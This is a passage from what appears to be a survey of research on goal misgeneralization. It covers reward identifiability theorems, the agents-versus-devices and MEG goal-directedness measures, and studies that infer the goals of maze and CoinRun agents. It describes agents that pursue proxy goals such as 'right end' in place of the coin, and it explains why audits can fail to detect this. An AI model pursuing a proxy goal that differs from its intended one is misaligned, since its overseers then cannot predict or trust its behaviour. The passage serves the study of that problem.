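Theorems 54 and 55 establish the same two things for the discount factor, this time because of potential shaping. The only condition is that the agent's actions affect where it goes in at least one state. Suppose an agent can go from a start to a finish directly or through a middle state, and we add $\gamma X$ to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract $X$ from the reward for leaving it. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, these changes cancel. If the discount factor is then lowered to 0.98 while the rewards stay the same, and $X$ is 1,000, the detour becomes more valuable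 by 10, which is the reward for a coin in CoinRun. The distortion can be made arbitrarily large by increasing $X$.

These results concern what can be guaranteed from one environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier proofs that observing an entropy-maximising agent under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how noisy the agent is. The ambiguity is of the experimental kind, so observing the agent in other environments can reduce it.

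### Does a smaller class of rewards help?

A natural objection is that the problematic rewards are implausible, such as one for an agent that likes diagonal moves and dislikes straight ones. Skalse and Abate consider three ways of using this intuition.

One approach is to have the algorithm prefer some rewards over others, such as simple ones. On its own this doesn't restore the guarantee, because a fixed rule for choosing among rewards that fit equally well will choose wrongly for some true rewards. Another approach is to assume something about the true reward. This doesn't help on its own either, because every reward is indistinguishable from others that lead to very different behaviour after the change.

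It can help if the true reward belongs to a restricted class and the algorithm returns only rewards from that class, because some of the theorems then no longer apply. For example, if the rewards in the class depend on the state and action but not on the next state, no two of them differ by S′-redistribution alone, so Theorems 52 and 53 do not apply. Similarly, if each reward in the class is given for only a single transition, no two of them differ by potential shaping, so Theorems 54 and 55 do not apply.

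The gain is smaller than it looks, though, because the two alterations can combine. Within the class of state-action rewards, one can still apply

$$R_2(s,a) = R_1(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$$

which leaves behaviour unchanged under the training dynamics. The expectation depends on those dynamics. Suppose an attempted step right in the corridor succeeds 90% of the time in training and 80% of the time later, and the agent otherwise stays put. The altered reward then overpays each attempt from cell $x$ by $0.1\,\gamma\,(\Phi(x+1) - \Phi(x))$, and $\Phi$ can be as steep as one likes.

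The coin case is worse because the class in the corridor contained only two rewards, both easy to describe and dependent only on the state, and behaviour in the training levels still fit both equally well. Removing "right end" from the class would give a definite answer, but only by assuming that the agent learned what its designers intended.

### Moving the coin is a different problem

IRL can't detect the coin agent's proxy because the rival rewards agree exactly on everything the agent does in training and differ only in states it has never visited. In the slippery grid, by contrast, the rival rewards differ on transitions the agent makes all the time, but the differences cancel on average. The transfer theorems therefore don't explain the coin case.

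Moving the coin need not change the dynamics. In the corridor, a step right takes the agent from cell 5 to cell 6 whether the coin is in cell 10 or cell 0. Only the starting state changes, and from the new one the agent visits 11 states that it could not reach before. The theorems don't cover this situation, because they compare two sets of dynamics on the same states and assume that the agent can reach all of them. Skalse and Abate suggest deleting unreachable states, but here that would remove every state in which the coin is not at the right end.

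*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general criterion: ambiguity about the reward is harmless for a given purpose if all the rewards that fit the data give the same answer for that purpose. The ambiguity between "coin" and "right end" is therefore harmless for computing a good policy for the training levels, but it prevents us from predicting what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else.

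Villin and colleagues list both problems separately. Some reward changes have no effect on behaviour, however many episodes the observer records, and Villin and colleagues trace these to potential shaping and to reward changes in unreachable states. They count the distribution of starting states as part of the "dynamics", which can cause confusion. A level with a moved coin has new dynamics in their sense but not in Skalse and Abate's. The permeable wall changes the dynamics in both senses, because a step right at the end of the level now has a different result and also leads to places the agent had never been.

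Amin and Singh distinguish an observer who knows the agent's whole policy from one who sees only its trajectories. Developers can in principle know the whole policy, because they can run their agent from any state. But to learn what the agent does when the coin is in cell 0, they have to put the coin there, which already means testing the agent on a new level.

### Proxies that are not quite perfect

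Many proxies fail occasionally even in training, and then the training levels contain evidence of the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy on that level is also optimal for the training reward. They don't require the converse, because they want to know whether training on the level would ever penalise an agent for following the proxy.

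Behaviour on the training levels can give some evidence of a proxy goal when several routes are optimal. Suppose the coin is one step up and one step to the right, so two routes are equally short, and the proxy is "get the coin, but leave the bottom row as soon as possible". The level is non-distinguishing, since going up first is optimal for the coin too. But a Boltzmann-rational agent whose only goal is the coin would go up first half the time. If an agent with the proxy goal would do so 90% of the time, then going up first in ten episodes out of ten favours the proxy by about 357 to 1. This evidence is fragile because a network may break ties one way out of habit, and inference with the Boltzmann model would then wrongly attribute the habit to a goal.

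Levels that do distinguish the goals are much more useful, even if they are rare. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy can count as nearly optimal in training and still pursue the proxy in deployment if the share of such levels in training is no larger than the shortfall in average return that training tolerates. The proof assumes each level is worth a return of at most 1, so rare mistakes barely lower the average.

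Inference multiplies the evidence from each episode instead of averaging it. If one of 100 recorded episodes has the coin in cell 0, the 99 ordinary ones leave the odds between "coin" and "right end" unchanged, and that one multiplies them by 59,049. In the grid mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the wrong goal could survive until about 10% of training levels distinguished the two goals. A record of the later stages of training could therefore already contain plenty of evidence against the training reward, if the behavioural model is right.

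Keys and chests is a harder case, because the two goals produce the same behaviour in the training levels apart from a few detours, and each detour changes the odds between the goals only slightly.

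## Can inference tell a wrong goal from no goal?

The calculations so far assumed that the agent has one of the candidate goals. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption because the posterior probabilities of the candidates always add up to 1. If the candidates are "coin" and "right end", one will usually get a higher probability than the other even if the agent moves at random. To separate goal misgeneralization from capability failure, the observer also has to consider that the agent may be pursuing none of the goals, and calculate how probable its behaviour would be in that case.

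### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' theorem to compare describing a system as a mechanism with describing it as an agent that pursues a goal. It starts from philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can predict a system either from its physics or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. For the policy network in AlphaGo, a Go program, a mechanical description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

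Orseau and colleagues call a system a *device* when they describe it as a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by the function it optimises. Both descriptions can apply to the same system, so they ask which one predicts its behaviour better.

For the agent description, they use Bayesian IRL. Each candidate reward determines the best actions in every state. The model agent takes a best action with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other action with probability $\varepsilon$. Since the observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$, they average over all values from 0 to 1. If there are four actions, exactly one is best at each step, and the system chooses it in $T_+$ of $T$ steps, the trajectory $\tau$ has probability

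$$p(\tau \mid R) = \frac{1}{3^{\,T-T_+}} \cdot \frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T_+}}$$

Averaging this over the candidate rewards, weighted by their prior probabilities, gives the *agent mixture* $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, the probability of the trajectory if the system is an agent with one of the candidate goals.

The *device mixture* $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is a similar average over rules. In the experiments, a triangle moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. A device can respond only to the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty or one of the four balloons) and to its own last move. This gives 24 possible situations, and the mixture averages over every way of assigning action probabilities to them. With equal prior probabilities for the two descriptions,

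$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

Suppose the triangle walks ten steps to the right along a corridor, with one balloon ahead and three behind. Under the goal "reach the balloon ahead", all ten steps are best actions, so the trajectory has probability 1/11. The other goals contribute almost nothing, so the agent mixture is about 1/44, or 0.023. If all ten steps fall in the same situation (empty cell ahead, last move right), the device mixture is about 0.0035. The probability of "agent" is then 0.87. "Device" keeps some probability because "keep going right" is also a simple rule.

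The next table gives results for trajectories that the researchers drew themselves. The numbers are negative natural logarithms of the two mixtures, so lower is better, and a gap of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
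| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another (one fixed goal) | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| The same trajectory (goal may change) | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| 100 random steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The wall-following triangle resembles the DistShift tree policy. In rooms where that policy gets stuck, this kind of comparison would probably classify it as a device, which would be correct.

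The verdict "device" can also mean that there are too few candidate goals. In the fifth row, the triangle looks like a device because no single balloon explains its path. When the researchers allowed the goal to change, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, the same path was strong evidence for "agent". An agent like the one trained with cheese near the corner could be misclassified in the same way, because it goes for the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

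On the random walk, a model that chooses uniformly among four actions scores $100 \ln 4 \approx 138.6$ over 100 steps, which is better than either mixture. Neither mixture describes the triangle well, but the method has to choose between them and gives "device" a probability of 0.92. So the "device" label covers both systems that follow a simple rule and systems that fit none of the hypotheses.

The result also depends on restricting which devices are considered. If every computer program counts as a device, with longer programs less probable, one of them is a planner that pursues the same goal as the agent. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most a fixed length to the description, the length of an interpreter for agents. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. A trained neural network is itself a rule from inputs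 to outputs, so the comparison is only informative if "device" means a fairly simple rule.

### A formal definition of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues built their formal definition on this comparison. Let $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ be a prior over rewards and $\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$ a prior over devices. The two mixtures are

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

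A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low training reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average over its trajectories there. If the reward is low but the inequality doesn't hold, the policy has failed in capability. As in ordinary Bayesian IRL, the same quantities also give a posterior over behavioural objectives, $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$, which would identify the agent's goal. The definition doesn't use this posterior, so a policy can count as misgeneralizing its goal without anyone knowing what the goal is.

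The test can wrongly classify an agent as having misgeneralized its goal, because the agent mixture includes the training reward. Suppose an agent heads for the coin but is so slow that the episode usually ends first. Its return is low and its path looks goal-directed, so it meets both conditions, although its goal is the intended one. The posterior would concentrate on the training reward, which would reveal the mistake, so it is worth computing even when the two mixtures give a clear answer.

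### The gridworld test

To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues computed both mixtures on a 20 × 20 grid. They used hand-written rules, not trained agents, to generate the trajectories of four policies, all imagined as having trained with the goal in one fixed square.

| Imagined policy | Rule for the trajectory | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | $P(\text{agent})$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
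| Competent, goal in its usual square | Shortest path to the usual square | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Shortest path to the usual square, with the goal elsewhere | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 50 random steps, unless it crosses the path it knows and follows that | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | Shortest path to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

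The comparison separates the capability failure from the other three, but not the misgeneralizing policy from the robust one. Both get 0.9999, and only the low return shows that the misgeneralizing policy has the wrong goal. The first two rows use the same rule, a shortest path from a random starting square to the usual goal square. The gap between 5.7 and 14.1 presumably comes from the particular paths, because the numbers appear to describe a single example of each type.

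The device mixture predicts the capability failure about as well as uniform guessing does, with a score of 69 against $50 \ln 4 \approx 69$ for 50 random steps. The agent mixture predicts it slightly worse. As with the random triangle, the probability of "agent" is low more because the inference found no goal than because it found a rule.

These were easy cases because the imagined agents followed shortest paths without mistakes, which fits the agent model's assumption of shortest paths with occasional mistakes. A trained network may hesitate, take detours or get stuck in a corner, as some of the maze agents did. The test confirms that the definition classifies clear examples as intended, but it doesn't show how well the definition would work on the networks that motivated it.

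According to the paper's appendix, the candidate goals were all the accessible squares plus the true goal square, with equal prior probabilities. Langosco and colleagues computed the agent mixture separately for each trajectory. They did not report the posterior over goals, so their experiment doesn't show whether inference would have picked out the square that the misgeneralizing policy was heading for.

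One trajectory would often be too little to identify that square. If an agent walks along a corridor and stops at a certain square, the recorded steps fit that square and also every square further along. A second episode, in which the agent comes from another direction, would rule most of these out. But this only works if the calculation assumes the same goal in both episodes:

$$\sum_R \eta_{\text{agt}}(R) \prod_i p_{\text{agt}}(\tau_i \mid R) \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \prod_i \sum_R \eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\, p_{\text{agt}}(\tau_i \mid R)$$

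The second expression allows a different goal in every episode. An agent that walked directly to a new random square each time would score as well on it as one that always went to the same corner.

Langosco and colleagues say their definition is limited in practice, because a useful prior over rewards is hard to choose and the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices restrictive, since it doesn't naturally cover systems made up of several agents.

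The heavy computation comes from the term $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)$, which requires working out what an agent with reward $R$ would do. On the grid, this means solving about 400 small planning problems. For a video game, the researchers considered training a new agent on each candidate reward and using its behaviour as the model. They call this intractable. Each of their training runs took about 30 GPU hours, so even 400 candidates would take about 12,000 GPU hours with one random seed each.

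Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train a classifier instead of computing the sum. They generate some policies to be nearly optimal for randomly drawn rewards and others at random, and the classifier estimates which group a new policy came from. In their random environments with ten states, the most useful feature was whether the policy took actions that left it in the same state. This method takes less computation, but it indicates only whether a policy looks goal-directed and doesn't infer a reward to compare with the training reward.

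### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the choice between agent and device with a continuous score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system is goal-directed towards a utility function $U$ to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising $U$" predicts its behaviour. (A utility function plays the same role here as a reward function.)

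To find out what that hypothesis predicts, they consider every level of expected utility that a policy could reach, from the worst to the best. For each level they take the most random policy that reaches it. In the settings considered here, this produces the maximum causal entropy policies from IRL, with one policy $\pi_\beta$ for each value of the rationality parameter $\beta$. Negative values are allowed, and describe a system that tries to keep $U$ low. The score uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the observed policy $\pi$ best, and subtracts the score for guessing uniformly among the $|A|$ actions:

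$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

Their example is a mouse in the middle of a short track, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best prediction is that the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, which corresponds to $\beta = \ln 2$. The expected logarithm of this prediction is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 = -0.50$, compared with $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. Any system also scores 0 with respect to something it can't influence.

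Fitting $\beta$ lets the observer avoid assuming how reliable the agent is, and makes the score independent of the units of utility. In standard maximum causal entropy IRL, which fixes $\beta$ at 1, the score depends on those units. The mouse that always gets the cheese has a predictive score of −0.13, but doubling all the utilities raises this to −0.018, so the same mouse looks more goal-directed. Under MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best $\beta$, so the prediction stays the same.

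MacDermott and colleagues give two algorithms. The first, for known utility functions, starts with some $\beta$, computes the policy $\pi_\beta$, and compares its expected utility with that of the observed policy. If the observed policy does better, the algorithm raises $\beta$, and otherwise it lowers it. The problem has a single peak, so these steps lead to the best value. The second, for unknown utility functions, represents the utility as a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and tunes them along with $\beta$. This search can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so the result is a lower bound on the true score. Both algorithms need to run new policies in the environment, so recordings alone are not enough.

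The second algorithm is close to IRL, since it finds the utility function that best predicts the behaviour. The agent mixture averages over goals, so adding many that don't fit lowers its probability, whereas MEG takes the maximum, so adding goals can raise its score but never lower it. If the utility can depend on the agent's own actions, every policy without randomness gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by restricting utility to other variables, such as the states the agent visits.

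### The narrower goal in CliffWorld

They tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 × 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while wind sometimes pushes it an extra square up. The goal square gives a reward of 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1. In one experiment they varied the goal region from one to four squares along both the top row and the last column, and computed an optimal policy for each version.

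| Length of goal region | MEG for the environment reward | MEG for the best utility found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

When the goal region was larger, the score for the environment reward fell, because many policies do well on an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best utility function stayed high. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so it does just as well on a utility function that rewards only those squares, and far fewer policies do well on that function. Their maps of where the policy spends its time support this explanation, although they did not show the fitted utility function itself.

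These policies were optimal for the environment reward, yet a narrower goal best explained their behaviour. An auditor testing for goal misgeneralization might compare the inferred utility with the true reward and wrongly conclude that the agent had learned a proxy. Starting the agent closer to one of the other goal squares would expose the error, since an optimal agent would then go there.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise the same difficulty in more general terms. For example, a mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or to stop being hungry. They argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a goal-directedness score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also allows many interpretations of one system as an agent. This may be tolerable for an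 audit if the interpretations all give the same prediction of what the system will do next, but in CliffWorld the predictions differ as soon as the agent starts somewhere else.

A second experiment replaced some of the policies' optimal actions with random ones. Even at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the environment reward scored only 2.4, while the best utility found scored 26.1. A likely reason is that random actions near a cliff can lose a lot of reward. Under the maximum entropy model, such mistakes should be rare, so the model can only account for them by treating the agent as nearly indifferent to the reward. A utility function that penalises falls less can explain them more easily. Here too, inference would favour the wrong goal for an agent that has the right one but sometimes makes mistakes.

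### The score depends on the levels

MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a utility function predicts behaviour in the situations the system actually meets. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if different first moves lead them to different parts of the environment.

The corridor with the coin shows what this means for a proxy goal. Suppose again that the agent steps right with probability 0.9. The "coin" hypothesis predicts that the agent steps towards the coin with a fixed probability, which is fitted to the data. The table gives the score per step.

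| Share of levels with the coin on the left | "Right end" | "Coin" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

In the training levels the two goals tie, as before. With half the coins on the left, the agent steps towards the coin as often as away from it, so "coin" has no predictive value. But if all the coins are on the left, "coin" scores high because the agent reliably moves away from it, and MEG gives the same score for avoiding something as for seeking it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when the agent avoids something. They also suggest that deliberately changing the environment might distinguish true goals, which should keep predicting behaviour after the change, from goals that predict it only on one distribution. They leave this to future work.

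### Missing skills and mistaken beliefs

A low score can also come from a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including agents and devices and MEG, don't separate an agent's goals from its capabilities. A coin agent that never learned to jump backwards would look indifferent to coins behind it. They propose comparing what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its skills:

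$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{return of random policy}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{best return with the agent's skills}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{return of random policy}]}$$

A value of 1 means the agent uses all its relevant skills, and a value below 0 means it does worse than random. By this measure, the agent that followed the anti-expert around the spheres would get a negative value on its training reward. The researchers estimated each skill by testing it separately. For example, they asked language models to estimate the height of a block from noisy measurements, and then to build the tallest possible tower, which requires the same estimates. Most models did not fully use their skills in the larger task, often because they took too few measurements. The approach requires a named goal that divides into separate skills, so it can check a suspected proxy but can't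 discover one.

If the proxy is named, one can also measure the policy's return on it. In the theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues about policies that are nearly optimal in training, the misgeneralizing policy is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls clearly short on the training reward. This comparison needs no device mixture, because an incompetent agent would do badly on both.

The direction of an agent's mistakes can also help tell a wrong goal from no goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a language model in small grids containing a key that had no use. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Mistakes that cluster around one object suggest an attraction to it, whereas a lack of skill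 should produce mistakes in other places too.

Finally, an agent may have the right goal and wrong beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies agents whose utility and training behaviour the observer knows. In its example, an AI system chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts the effects of both on its patients. It then treats people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models of the disease match everything observed so far but favour opposite treatments for the new patients, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

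The coin agent could be a similar case. An agent that wants the coin, but has learned that coins are always at the end of the level, would also run past a coin it failed to recognise. IRL normally assumes that the agent knows how its environment works, so it would attribute this behaviour to the goal "right end". Watching the agent after it reaches the end and finds no coin would help, because an agent that wanted the coin should start looking for it.

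## What does inference return for agents trained in mazes?

Langosco and colleagues tried their definition on hand-written paths, and MacDermott and colleagues tried their score on policies computed for a small grid. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young studied 298 neural network agents that had learned their goals from pixels, and inferred what the agents valued from their choices. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a large trial of the diagnostic.

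### One goal in training, two objects in the test

Each agent learned to find one object in a maze. The mazes were 8 × 8 grids in which each cell had a 20% chance of being a wall. Reaching the goal gave a reward of +1, and every other step gave −0.1. An episode ended when the agent reached the goal or after 200 steps. The goal was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which makes 12 possible goals.

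Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goals for 3 million steps, using PPO, which had also produced the coin agent. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. They skipped blue goals in the second stage because red and blue each fill a single colour channel, so blue would have repeated the results for red. The main analysis covers these 108 agents, 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage. The full set of 298 also includes agents trained alongside a distractor, a second object that had no effect on the reward.

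Each test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added a new colour (green) and two new shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond), so there were 24 possible objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair. The researchers recorded how often the agent reached each object first, and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

For a one-stage agent, the training goal appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs. In the other 253, the training reward does not favour either object, so any preference comes from how the network generalised.

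### From choices to scores

Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are an agent's scores for two objects, the probability that it picks A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

This is the Boltzmann-rational model with objects in place of actions. A lead of 100 points means the agent picks A 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means 91%. The model is restrictive because 24 scores have to account for 276 pairs. If an agent picks A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, the model implies that it picks A over C at 6 to 1. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

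The researchers also included "reached neither object" as a competitor, with its score fixed at zero. A negative score therefore means that the agent usually fails to reach an object when no other object is present. Most scores were negative.

To test the scores, Brown and Young fitted them to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest, rotating the held-out quarter. The scores identified the favoured object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is an average over all the agents, including those trained with distractors, and excludes pairs in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average. Some of this error is sampling noise, since 100 episodes measure a 50% rate only to within about 5 points.

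Most agents ranked unfamiliar objects, such as a green ring and a black diamond, in a fairly stable order, although training did not require this consistency. An agent that had only looked for red crosses could have behaved erratically when it met such objects.

### What the agents valued

Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all the objects with a given colour or shape. The agent trained on red crosses scored crosses far above red objects, while the agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and weakly preferred diamonds. During training, colour and shape always came together, so the reward could not have favoured one over the other. Across the one-stage agents, shape carried over to new objects more strongly than colour. The cross was the strongest feature, and black, also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest.

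Averaging biases this comparison slightly toward shape. The test has six shapes and four colours, so the average for "cross" covers four objects and the average for "red" covers six. An agent that valued only red crosses would therefore appear to care more about crosses (a quarter of the red cross's value) than about red (a sixth). This bias can't explain the result for the red-diamond agent, which appeared to care more about red than about diamonds.

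Agents often kept their first-stage goals after the second stage. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, and it valued crosses as well. Its second-stage mazes contained no blue diamonds, so it lost no reward by still wanting them. On average, the two-stage agents showed the same pattern when compared with agents whose first goal had a different colour or shape.

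When the second goal shared a feature with the first, training on it made the agent value the shared feature more and limited how much it came to value the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Reversing the order of the goals could change the final values considerably.

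The researchers also found what they call feature confusion, in which training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another feature that was not part of the goal. In the model they later fitted to the data, training on diamonds raises the value of circles, which no agent had encountered in training, and training on crosses lowers the value of rings.

The preference for shape is the opposite of what the yellow-gem test found, where agents trained on a yellow line mostly chose by colour. Brown and Young connect their result to earlier findings that convolutional networks, which are standard for images, tend to categorise by shape. But the yellow-gem agents were also convolutional networks, trained with the same algorithm. The experiments differ in network design, colours (yellow fills two colour channels), shapes and backgrounds. Neither study compares the two set-ups, so the cause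 of the difference is unknown. An auditor can't assume that agents prefer shape, or colour, just because agents in another game did.

### Predicting the values from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, $\mathbf{w}$, one for each colour and shape. An object with features $\phi$ (a list with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere) has the value

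$$v = \phi \cdot S\mathbf{w}$$

$S$ is a 10 × 10 *saliency matrix*, which sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning about one feature affects the others. The agent reaches a lone object with probability $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

The method simulates each stage of training by adjusting $\mathbf{w}$ to raise the probability of reaching that stage's goal, plus a bonus for randomness with weight $\tau$. The adjustment stops when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$, because beyond that point the loss of randomness outweighs the gain in reward. If the stage starts from $\mathbf{w}_0$ and has no distractor, it ends at approximately

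$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{w}_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S\mathbf{w}_0}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\; S^\top \phi$$

The numerator is the amount by which the goal's value falls short of $1/\tau$. The settings of $\mathbf{w}$ that give the goal a value of $1/\tau$ form a hyperplane, and the formula moves $\mathbf{w}$ to the nearest point on it. Training under this method is therefore a series of projections.

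Suppose $\tau = 1$, all values start at zero, and the goal is a red cross. Training requires only that the values of "red" and "cross" add up to 1. If the two features are equally salient, each gets 0.5. If "cross" is twice as salient as "red", it gets 0.8 and "red" gets 0.2, because the shares are proportional to the squares of the saliences. The agent will then chase blue crosses much more than red rings, although the training reward does not distinguish between them. As with the coin and the right-hand end, the reward fixes only the sum, and the network's learning speeds determine each feature's share.

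The formula also explains why old goals persist. A second stage of training changes the value of an earlier goal only to the extent that the new goal resembles it. With Brown and Young's fitted parameters, the value of a blue diamond is 1.43 after training on blue diamonds and still 1.17 after further training on red crosses. In a maze with both objects, the formula predicts that an agent trained in both stages will reach the red cross 50% of the time, the blue diamond 38% and neither 12%. For an agent trained only on red crosses, it predicts 78%, 3% and 19%.

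The crowding-out effect comes from the numerator. After training on red diamonds, a red cross already has a value of about −0.04 instead of −1.38, so the second stage needs to raise it only about half as much, and "cross" gains correspondingly less.

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 parameters to all 298 agents and measured the error as the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much predicted and observed probabilities differ. The table compares the method with simpler ones and with the best possible result when each agent has its own parameters.

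| Model | Parameters | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0 | 0.368 |
| Only the last stage of training counts | 57 | 0.204 |
| All stages count, in no particular order | 57 | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.151 |
| Separate feature values for each agent | 2,980 | 0.125 |
| Separate object scores for each agent | 7,152 | 0.092 |

Training history clearly matters, but the order of the stages adds little overall, though it does affect goals that share a feature. The error was almost the same (0.153) on held-out training histories. When fitted only to one-stage agents, the method predicted two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for assuming equal chances. It picked the favoured object in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% excluding episodes where the agent reached neither object.

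Such a method could naturally supply the prior for inverse reinforcement learning. An auditor who knows that an agent trained on blue diamonds before red crosses could give "blue diamonds" a substantial prior probability before watching the agent play. This is difficult because fitting $S$ took the recorded choices of a few hundred agents with the same architecture.

### How good a test of the diagnostic is it?

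Brown and Young describe their inference as simple compared with IRL. They use only the outcome of each episode, whereas IRL would use every step. The auditor therefore doesn't need a model of the maze or a discount factor, either of which could be wrong. But the outcome doesn't show whether the agent walked straight to an object or bumped into it by accident. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured such accidents in their 5 × 5 mazes by testing an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. If accidents were that common in the 8 × 8 mazes, an agent that wanted only one of two objects would appear to prefer it by only 4 to 1, a lead of about 240 points. An agent that wandered at random would also reach objects and earn scores for them.

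Outcomes can mislead in CoinRun for the same reason. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from any interest in coins.

Giving each object a single score also assumes that the agent's preference is the same in every maze. Mini and colleagues found that their agent's choice between cheese and corner depended on the distances involved. Brown and Young's scores average over such effects, so they could predict the overall proportions well but the agent's behavior in a particular maze poorly.

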